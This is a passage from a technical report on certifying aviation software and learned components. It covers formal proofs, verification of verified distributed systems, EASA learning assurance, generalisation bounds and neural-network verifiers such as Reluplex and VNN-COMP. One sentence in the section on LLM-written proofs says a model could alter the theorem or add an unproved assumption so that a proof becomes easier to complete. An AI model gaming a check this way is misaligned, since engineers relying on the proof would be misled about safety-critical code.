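Let *r* be the horizontal distance to the other aircraft now, and *h* its height above one's own. The advice to climb is safe if, for every future time *t*,

|*r* − *ct*| > 500 or *h* < *z*(*t*) − 100

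An aircraft is inside the region if even the slowest permitted climb would put it more than 100 feet above the other aircraft whenever the two are close horizontally. A faster climb increases that distance. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion to prove that an aircraft that starts inside the region never comes dangerously close to the other.

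Suppose the freighter is flying level and another aircraft approaches at the same height, with a closing speed of 500 feet per second (about 300 knots). The advice is to climb at 25 feet per second. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared, the freighter reaches that speed after about 3 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and from then on *z*(*t*) = 25*t* − 39. It needs to gain more than 100 feet, which takes 5.6 seconds. The advice is therefore safe only if the other aircraft is more than about 3,300 feet away. If the freighter flies level for 5 seconds before responding, the distance becomes 5,800 feet.

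If the other aircraft is instead 200 feet above the freighter and 5,000 feet away, the freighter would have to gain 300 feet to pass safely above it, which it can do only from more than about 7,300 feet away. Advice to climb therefore falls outside the safe region, but "do not climb" is safe because the freighter stays 200 feet below the other aircraft.

Jeannin and colleagues extended the region to allow for a pilot's delay and for later advice that strengthens or reverses the first. When they compared the regions with a development version of ACAS X, they found situations in which the table's advice fell outside them. A pilot who followed that advice could still come dangerously close to the other aircraft, even if that aircraft did nothing unexpected.

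Not all of these conflicts are plain mistakes, because the optimisation balances the average risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts, while the theorem covers the worst response a pilot may make while still obeying the advice. The developers might reasonably accept a conflict that hardly ever arises, but they can choose to do so deliberately only if they know where the conflicts are. Random simulation could easily miss a narrow region in which the advice is unsafe.

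The main weakness is that the theorem no longer applies if the other aircraft maneuvers. Two aircraft often receive advice at the same time, and a pilot who sees the freighter may turn or descend. The freighter's avoidance network also advises turns, so its engineers would have to derive new regions from curved paths.

### Where the bugs were in proved systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. In each system, several computers cooperate to store data, and the proofs are meant to show that the computers stay consistent with one another. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Some bugs crashed servers, and others made the systems return wrong results to users.

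Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. The proofs assumed that this layer delivered messages and restored saved data correctly, and sometimes it did not. Three were in specifications, one of which was too weak to rule out carrying out the same request twice. The other two were in the verification tools, one of which could make the tools accept an incorrect program if the prover was interrupted.

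Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. In the form used throughout this report, where system S has property P under assumptions A, most of the failures were in A and a few were in P. CompCert showed the same pattern. The proofs were reliable for the parts the theorems covered but gave little information about the code next to them.

Aviation developers will probably find more of these bugs before the software enters service, because DO-333 requires them to justify each assumption and they still have to test the complete program on its real computer. The connecting layer is a sensible place to concentrate those tests. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that focused on this layer, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

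### Proofs written by language models

Few companies will pay for 23 lines of proof per line of code. Language models may change that, because a proof is unusually safe to delegate. However the model produces the proof, even by guessing, a separate checker will reject it if any step is wrong, so engineers have to trust the checker but not the model. They must also make sure that the model has not altered the theorem or added an unproved assumption, since either would make the proof easier to complete.

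*VeruSAGE* (2025) tested language models on 849 proof tasks for systems software written in Rust, taken from eight real projects that people had already verified. The best combination of a model and supporting tools completed over 80% of them, and over 90% of a separate set of tasks that human experts had not yet finished. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) gave models a formal specification and required them to write both the program and its proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language whose prover does much of the work automatically, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the argument. Newer models would probably do better on both benchmarks.

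These results suggest that a project like seL4 could need much less labour. At Airbus, the obvious places to reduce labour are the loop invariants and the tenth of the proofs that were not automatic. But total labour would fall by a smaller proportion than the labour on proofs, because engineers would still have to run the tests on the flight computer, justify the assumptions and qualify the checker.

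They would also have to get the specification right, and a checker cannot help much with that. *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, measured how well models write specifications. The best model's specifications were correct and complete for only about half the tasks, which were short exercises with known answers. The freighter has no known correct specification to compare against, and a model that wrote both the code and the specification could make the same mistake in both.

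## Building a learned component that can be assured

The tests and proofs for the freighter's pitch-control law check code against a written requirement. The freighter's avoidance and runway networks offer much less to check in this way, because no engineer chose a network's numbers, called weights, to meet a particular requirement.

### Where the conventional procedure stops working

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that changes negative numbers to zero. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the right answers for many examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The code that runs the trained network in flight is short, and developers can review and test it under DO-178C like any other code.

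The requirements are harder to write. Developers can require the network to report the edges of the runway, but how it treats a runway half covered in snow depends on its training examples. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe a system that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis. They treat its data sets as the high-level requirements and the trained networks as the low-level requirements. This is a reasonable translation, but reviewers cannot find contradictions in a folder of images by reading it, as they can with written requirements.

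Traceability also fails. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, discuss a runway detector for an autonomous cargo aircraft from the company Xwing. They point out that such networks often have millions of weights, and that different groups of weights matter for different inputs, so nobody can trace the effect of a single weight. A network may also pick up behaviour that nobody asked for. If nearly every runway in the training images has grass on both sides, the network might come to depend on the grass. In a conventional project, the designers would have to report this dependence as a derived requirement, but here nobody knows that it exists.

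Structural coverage becomes almost meaningless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. If the avoidance network were trained on examples with left and right swapped, the code would be the same and one test would still run all of it, but the aeroplane would turn towards other aircraft.

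### Copying a function and recognising a runway

These problems are less serious when the network replaces an existing function. Collins Aerospace, for example, used a compact network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Another example is ACAS X, whose table of advice is hard to fit on certified flight computers. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) discuss networks that compress the table.

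In both cases, engineers can specify the network's behavior exactly, because it must give the same answer as the original. With a table, they can check every entry instead of a sample. The compressed version will get some entries wrong, but engineers can store those entries separately and look them up. Werner and colleagues mention a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the data correct.

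If the freighter's avoidance network copies such a table, its engineers can specify it in the same way, as long as they add a rule for positions between entries. But a perfect copy would include any unsafe advice in the table, such as the cases Jeannin and colleagues found in ACAS X.

The only reference for the runway network is a person's judgement of where the runway is in each image, because there is no existing system for the network to copy. Engineers can require the network to agree with people, within a stated error, on a stated share of images. This statistical requirement covers the population of images as a whole and does not define the correct answer for an image that nobody has labelled.

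Some functions fall between these two cases. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from its behaviour at take-off. A ground crew could weigh the helicopter on scales, but no simple formula gives its weight from flight measurements. The paper therefore specifies a maximum average error.

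### The W-shaped process

EASA replaces the missing steps with learning assurance, the planned work that shows, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must reach a stated level of performance, generalise (work on data it did not train on) and be robust (keep working when something disturbs its inputs).

EASA developed the procedure with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft, in two projects called CoDANN. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The new procedure adds a second V for the learning, so the drawing looks like a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe these steps between the usual system requirements and the usual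 system tests:

1. Collect and label data that match the requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Choose the candidate network designs, the measures of success and the training equipment.
3. Train the candidates and use the validation set to pick the best one.
4. Evaluate that network on the test set, and study its failures.
5. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
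6. Check the converted version for accuracy, speed and memory use.
7. Check independently that the developers used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

All of this depends on a good description of the operating conditions. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and those for the learned component the operational design domain (ODD). Carmakers, however, use "ODD" for the whole system. Werner and colleagues explain that the component's ODD needs more detail because developers use it to decide which data to collect and to judge whether the collection is complete.

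For example, the freighter's operational domain might allow landings in light snow by day. The ODD for its runway network would also have to specify the distance to the runway, the angle of approach, the position of the sun and the amount of dirt on the lens, with a permitted range for each and an estimate of how often each value occurs.

### Checking whether the data are complete

Dmitriev and colleagues turned the operating conditions of their sign reader into requirements for the data. The images had to cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. They then used a tool to count the images that met each requirement.

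Counting the images in a data set by weather can reveal gaps. One set had 552 images, with 228 in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow. Those four figures add up to 480, so 72 images apparently have no weather label.

Counting each condition separately does not show which combinations the set includes, such as snow at dusk in Boston. The conditions form 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, and at least 744 of them have no image. The network may handle many of these well, but the image count is not evidence that it does.

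Developers also have to decide how many rare cases to include in the test set. Suppose 1% of approaches are in fog, and the runway network fails on 10% of foggy images and 1% of others. A test set that is half fog would give an error rate of 5.5%, while the rate in service would be about 1.1%. A test set with natural proportions would give the right overall rate, but only about ten of every 1,000 images would show fog. Durand and colleagues recommend including the rare cases and weighting the results by how often each case occurs, which has to be estimated reliably.

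Labels can introduce further mistakes. Xwing hired outside contractors to mark the runway edges in each image, and checked a random sample from each batch. If the contractors had consistently included the paved shoulder in the runway, the network would have learned to do the same, and testing would not have revealed the error because the test labels would have contained it too.

The Xwing team kept 3,488 real images from nine flights as its test set. It put all the images from any one landing on the same side of the split between training and test data, because neighbouring images are almost identical and a network could otherwise do well on the test by memorising them. It also proposed that a separate team hold the test images and return only the results.

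The team made the unusual choice to train the network on all 65 airports where its cargo airline flew, and called this "healthy" overfitting. This makes sense for an operator with a fixed list of destinations, and it probably makes flights to those airports safer. But it also means the test results are weak evidence of how the network would perform at an airport added later.

### From a trained network to a flight computer

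Helicopters have no weight sensor, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, and use a deliberately pessimistic total. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show how much life remains in mechanical parts.

Valot and colleagues describe a network that estimates an aircraft's weight from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each taken 25 times at half-second intervals. The average error had to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and on the test set it was 1.9%. The network also had to explain more than 80% of the variation in weight between take-offs, and it explained 84.9%.

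Because a test set is only a sample, Valot and colleagues also required 99% confidence that the average error over all operations lay within 5% of the measured value. They calculated that this would take more than 1,811 samples, and they had 2,110. They also used a second method, which repeatedly resamples the test data, to estimate with the same confidence that the average error was below 2%. Both methods assume that the samples are independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger if many of them came from the same few helicopters.

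An average can also hide large errors. An estimator that is wrong by 1.5% on 97 take-offs and by 15% on another three also has an average error of 1.9%. That may not matter for tracking wear on parts, but for terrain warnings those three take-offs could matter more than the other 97. Engineers would therefore also need a requirement that limits large errors.

The ODD for the weight estimator gives a lower and an upper limit for each measurement. These limits are easy to check in flight, but they permit many combinations of values that the data may not cover. Dividing each of the 14 measurements into just "low" and "high" produces 16,384 combinations, far more than the number of test samples. Many of these are physically impossible. Valot and colleagues allow for extra rules that mark the output as invalid where data are scarce or the network performs badly.

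The team next had to make the network run on an aircraft computer. The original design included functions with no upper limit, so a calculation could overflow. The team replaced them with functions that keep every value between 0 and 1. This changes the network's answers slightly, and developers may have to train it further to recover lost accuracy.

They then wrote the new design in SCADE and used its qualified generator to produce the C code. They kept the weights in a separate data file so that they could retrain the network without changing the program. To show that the program could handle later weights too, they limited the overall size of the weights and calculated the range of possible values at each layer, using the same idea as abstract interpretation. The calculation showed that no value would overflow.

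Finally, they compared the converted network with the original on every sample in the test set and required the answers to be identical to the last bit. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and settings passed. In the ninth, the compiler used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step and rounds only once, rather than after each operation as usual, so the last digits differed. A stricter compiler setting solved the problem.

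Because the original network and the version in the aircraft gave the same answer on every test sample, the team can apply the original's test results to the aircraft version. This does not prove that the two would match on every other input, but it is better evidence for the conversion than most projects have. It is evidence only about the conversion, so if the original network is wrong about a certain kind of take-off, the copy will be equally wrong.

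### Two networks that check each other

Dmitriev and colleagues wanted their sign reader to reach level C. At this level, it could warn the crew or apply the brakes if the aircraft was about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. They analysed 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly. Four more concern tests of the final program, and they covered these by testing the networks themselves.

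That left five objectives they could not meet in the usual way, including traceability and test coverage. They argued that the system's design made up for this. Two networks process each image, and a simple monitor compares their results. If the networks identify different signs, or draw boxes around different parts of the image, the monitor marks the output as invalid.

The team tried hard to make the two networks different, and different people developed each one. One has a 19-layer core, runs in MATLAB and was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear. The other has a 50-layer core, runs in Python and was trained on images from another simulator, X-Plane.

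This is N-version programming with networks, so again nobody can assume that the two fail independently. Both learned signs from simulated images, for example, so a real sign with peeling paint or glare from a wet surface might mislead both. Dmitriev and colleagues do not report how often the two networks agreed on a wrong answer, the figure that matters most for their argument.

The comparison was also lenient. The monitor divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts any result above 0.32. Two boxes of equal size offset by half their width score about 0.33, so they pass. The team chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and a stricter limit would have rejected more correct answers. To choose the limit on safety grounds, they would have needed to know how many dangerous errors each setting lets through.

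The second network had an average precision of 100% on its own test set, but the test images came from the same simulator as the training images. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the network would work at real airports.

### What 10,000 test images can show

A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a network may do on new data than on the data in hand. The most useful one for a test set comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Count each image as right or wrong, and let *n* be the number of images. The probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more is

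*P*(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(40) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 images, ε is about 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points. If the network is wrong on 2% of the test images, its true error rate is between about 0.6% and 3.4%. This result holds for a network of any size, because the calculation uses only the network's right and wrong answers.

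Adding images reduces ε slowly. Cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many images, so a million images would bring it down to 0.14 points.

The inequality assumes that the test images come from the same conditions, in the same proportions, as those in service. Suppose that 5% of the images in service show something absent from the test set, such as a new kind of runway lighting, and that the network fails on all of them. If it also fails on 2% of the other images, its overall error rate is 6.9%. Testing it on more images from the old conditions would not reveal this.

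Developers must also choose the network before they see the test results. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several networks on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control the process carefully. If developers try 100 networks and keep the best, it may have scored well on those images by luck. They can correct for this by allowing for a misleading result for any of the 100, which raises ε from 1.4 to about 2.0 points.

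### Why bounds based on complexity are so loose

Developers would also like a guarantee from the training data, since they have much more of it. But training in effect chooses one network from an enormous number of candidates, so the correction for choosing the best is enormous too.

A fairly small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible weight settings. Applying the same correction to 10,000 training images gives an ε of about 33, or 3,300 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound, though true, is useless. Reducing ε to 1.4 points would take about 60 billion independent images.

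This simple count treats every setting of the weights as equally important, although many settings produce nearly the same network. Classical theory uses better measures of complexity, but their bounds for large networks are usually far too loose as well. Large networks often do well on new data even when the theory cannot guarantee it, so a loose bound does not mean that a network is bad. An untouched test set usually provides much stronger evidence.

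### Images from the same flight

Ten thousand video frames provide less evidence than 10,000 independent images, because neighbouring frames show the same runway in the same light through the same dirty lens. If the network fails on one frame, it will probably fail on the next.

If the 3,488 images in Xwing's test set were independent, ε would be about 2.3 points. If the learned component got either every image from a flight right or every one wrong, the team would in effect have only nine observations, and ε would be about 45 points.

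The truth is somewhere in between. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent images by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same flight. Xwing had about 388 images per flight. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,488 images would be equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and ε would be roughly 14 points. Filming the same approaches at twice the frame rate would add thousands of images but almost no new information, so developers who want a tighter bound need more flights.

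### How far this is from one in a billion

Hoeffding's inequality gives a needlessly high limit on the error rate when errors are very rare. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent images, the 3/T rule gives a tighter limit of about 3 errors in 10,000 images.

That limit is per image, while aviation's one-in-a-billion target is per flight hour, and one bad image need not cause an accident. In Xwing's design, conventional software tracks the runway from frame to frame, checks that its shape makes sense and compares the result with other sources of position. An isolated error would probably have no effect, but a long run of similar errors might pass these checks. Engineers therefore need to measure failures per approach rather than per image.

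Durand and colleagues set a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches for the detector alone. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. A target of one in a billion would take about 3 billion.

To reduce the number of tests, Durand and colleagues simulate landing approaches near the boundary between success and failure, then fit a statistical model to estimate how often the detector would fail overall. In an example that they deliberately stopped early, the estimate was 5.8 failures per 1,000 approaches, or 58 times the target. One remedy they suggest is to narrow the ODD by using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

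Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is often the most practical way to make a learned component safer. But the example varied only the distance and angle of approach, so its estimate does not account for changes in sun, snow or dirt. Adding those would make the simulation more realistic but much harder to validate.

### What CoDANN and MLEAP concluded

Cima and colleagues report that by the end of the second CoDANN project in 2021, the two projects had investigated every step of the W-shaped process. They stress that a performance guarantee is of little use unless it still holds after the network is converted to run on the aircraft's computer. They also consider it essential to check in flight that the inputs still resemble the development data. CoDANN mostly established what developers need to show, but left open how they can show it.

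EASA's *MLEAP* (2024) summarises a later two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for methods of assuring learned components. They experimented with three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables. The goals were to get no more than 10% of words wrong in transcription and to reach 95% accuracy in finding damage. Those figures may be good enough to help a human inspector, but they fall far short of the targets for flight controls.

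The MLEAP team identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. No method it tried could measure even a few of them separately. The methods gave useful hints, but experts had to interpret them. The basic difficulty is that measuring what is missing from a data set requires knowing everything that could occur.

The team obtained precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks, which gave it some confidence that these networks would perform as well on new data as they had in testing. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive. On some measures based on the size of the weights, networks with better scores even tended to do worse on new data.

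The team also warned against relying on a single accuracy figure. At 95% accuracy, the errors may be scattered harmlessly or concentrated in one dangerous situation. The freighter's tracking software can probably cope if the runway network fails on a random 5% of frames. But the network could have the same overall accuracy and fail on every frame at one airport when the sun is low, and the freighter might then be unable to land there.

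Formal methods helped most with robustness, although one member of the team, Numalis, sells a tool for this kind of analysis. Except for some networks with few inputs, the methods could mostly prove only local properties. For example, engineers might prove that small changes in brightness do not alter the network's answer for one image of a runway. They would have to repeat the proof for each new image, and could never cover every image the camera might take.

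## Proving properties of a neural network

A test set can only sample the situations that a network will meet. But a trained network is a fixed formula, so engineers can also try to prove something about many inputs at once, including inputs that nobody has tested. They choose a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, and try to prove that

for every *x* in *X*, the network's output *N*(*x*) is in *Y*

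For the freighter's avoidance network, *X* might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is close on the left, and *Y* every output that does not advise a left turn. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks use ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), the function that changes negative numbers to zero. A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

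*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1

Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* is at most 1.5. The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

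The remedy is to split the problem by the sign of *x*. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so *y* is between 0 and 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −*x*, so *y* is again between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every permitted input, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Calculating ranges through the network layer by layer is called bound propagation. It is a form of abstract interpretation, which Airbus uses on flight-control code. When the bounds for a case are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the case, drops the parts that the new bounds prove, and splits the rest again. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier also runs the network on inputs that seem likely to violate the property, in case one is a counterexample. If the property had been that *y* is at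 most 0.9, splitting could not have proved it, because *x* = 1 is a counterexample.

Tighter bounds mean less splitting. A verifier can bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number. For *x* between −1 and 1,

ReLU(*x*) ≤ (1 + *x*)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2

When the verifier adds these, *x* cancels out, leaving *y* ≤ 1 without any splitting. The best current verifiers calculate such lines on graphics processors, adjust their slopes to tighten the bound, and split only the cases still unproved.

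### Why no verifier is always fast

Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, giving zero. A network with 300 of them therefore has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Good bounds usually rule out nearly all of these combinations, but no known method does so quickly for every network.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, by running the network on it, but that a fast method of deciding whether one exists would also solve a huge family of other problems that have resisted fast solution for decades. One of these is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must make a list of clauses true, each with three parts, such as "*a* or *b* or *c*". Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into a network.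 With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron handles each clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0, the neuron outputs 1 and the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the neuron outputs 0 and the result is 1. The network represents "not *a*" as 1 − *a*. It adds up the results for all the clauses. With 50 clauses, the total can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that can decide whether the total can reach 50 has solved the puzzle. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

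This result applies to the worst case. Networks trained for practical tasks seldom encode logic puzzles, and a verifier may check these networks fairly quickly.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The best-known test of this is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. It gives the same five kinds of advice as the freighter's avoidance network. Its table of advice takes up over 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less memory. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

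The flight computer chooses a network according to the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. The network scores each of the five possible pieces of advice, and the computer selects the one with the lowest score.

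Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. While searching for a counterexample, it lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and corrects this later. It considers a neuron's two cases separately only after correcting that neuron five times. Once it had done this for about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

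Two of the properties require the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead at close range. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks to which they apply. It also proved that one network advises a hard right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Some proofs were slow. Reluplex took 50 hours to show that one network advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. It ran out of time on another property, that a network never advises a hard turn when the aircraft are well separated in height.

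The verification found counterexamples to two properties. One property was that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The property was therefore wrong, or at least stricter than necessary. The other counterexample was a real fault, in which a network did not match the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already shown the same mismatch, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

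### Collisions that the network properties missed

Each of these properties concerns a single run of a single network, and proving it may establish little about safety. One of the two properties about an aircraft directly ahead covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying almost straight at each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. They will meet in less than a second. In that time, even a hard turn moves the aeroplane sideways by only about 20 feet, and pilots and regulators count anything within 500 feet horizontally as a near-collision. The network provably advises something other than "clear of conflict", but if the aircraft are at the same height, it's too late for any turn to help.

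The important question is whether the earlier advice keeps the aircraft out of that position. To answer it, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the network gives advice, the aeroplane moves, and the network receives new inputs. Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the same 45 networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aeroplane follows each second's advice exactly and immediately. Real conditions are much harder, so the system should at least be safe under these.

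Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions:

1. Round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the network, so that it has a finite number of possible inputs.
2. Divide all possible near-collisions into groups, 1,267,200 of them on the first attempt.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Run the networks there, and keep only the positions from which their advice really leads to the near-collision.
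4. Repeat until no positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (10 nautical miles), where the system does not yet operate.

If no positions remain for any group, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets back to 60,760 feet, it has found a path from an ordinary starting position to a near-collision. The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

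In one encounter, the aeroplane is slow and the other aircraft is fast. The system commands a turn as soon as the other aircraft comes into range, but the turn is not enough. In a more worrying encounter, the aeroplane is already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft approaching from behind when the system turns it back. In another, the advice changes from a gentle left turn to a hard right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passes from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale.

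Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant height and found about 17 near-collisions per batch. In all of them, the aeroplane was flying slower than 453 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were losing vertical separation, most batches contained no near-collisions.

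Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the aeroplane flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof would not cover the freighter, which might cruise at about 300 feet per second. It also does not cover the original networks, but developers could build the rounding into the aircraft so that the flight computer runs exactly the system that was checked.

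These networks had passed most of their individual checks, but the checks did not test whether the system would avoid near-collisions. A defender of ACAS Xu could object that the networks were an early prototype and that some of the encounters are very unlikely. Developers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by how much it reduces the total number of near-collisions, and a system can do well on that measure while causing a few of its own. The counterexamples do not show how often such encounters would happen in service, or whether each fault began in the table or in the network's copy of it. Jeannin and colleagues had already found unsafe advice in the table of the original ACAS X.

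Checking properties of the network alone is still useful for finding local mistakes, such as the disagreement with the table. But a proof that the freighter keeps its minimum distance has to cover the network, how the aeroplane turns and the advice repeated every second.

One way to include all this is to join the controller, a model of the vehicle's motion and a safety certificate into a single network. The certificate is a function that marks out a set of states. The verifier must prove that the set contains no unsafe state and that the vehicle never leaves the set once inside it. The proof uses the same induction as the one for the freighter's mode logic, applied to continuous motion. This method has worked on small control problems with two to six state variables, but the proof depends on an accurate model of the motion.

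### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools took part in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool scores 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, 0 for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer.

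The winner was α,β-CROWN, which uses the straight-line bounds and splitting described above. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. By 2024 its team had already won four years in a row (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). PyRAT, a French tool based on abstract interpretation, came third.

A newcomer called Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. If an agent can write a competitive verifier that quickly, a shortage of tools is unlikely to be holding this field back.

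One entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample and then calculates bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

The size of a network matters less than one might expect:

| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Settled by the best tool |
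|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Collins Aerospace part-life estimators | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Image generators joined to distance estimators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Simple image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| Deeper image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

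Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The image generators are much larger but have only five inputs that can vary, so there is less to search. The image classifiers are harder to check because every pixel can change separately, even though their pictures are at most 32 by 32 pixels. A million-pixel colour frame from the freighter's camera would have about 1,000 times as many inputs.

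These percentages depend on which problems the organisers and participants chose. For the deeper classifiers, they removed images that a quick calculation could settle. The hardest set came from classifiers whose training was meant to make proof easier, and included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The best tool settled 63% of that set. The set was drawn from 60,000 problems, of which only about 5% had timed out.

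### Which certification objectives a proof could support

The part-life estimators in the table come from work that Collins Aerospace did with the European regulator, EASA. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA's summary of the project's 2023 report, says that formal methods can help to assess a learned component's stability, its robustness, and whether it behaves as intended. Each of these corresponds to objectives in EASA's guidance for machine learning. The project also used formal methods together with statistics to assess data quality.

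The example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, from a series of sensor readings. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong answer has time to come to light before it does harm. As Ladner and colleagues describe the version used in the competition, the properties are of three kinds:

- **Robustness:** if between 2 and 16 of the readings change by a stated amount, from 5% to 40%, the estimate stays within limits.
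- **Monotonicity:** if certain readings move steadily in one direction, so does the estimate. More vibration, for example, should not lengthen the predicted life.
- **If-then rules:** if the readings are in given ranges, the estimate is in an expected range.

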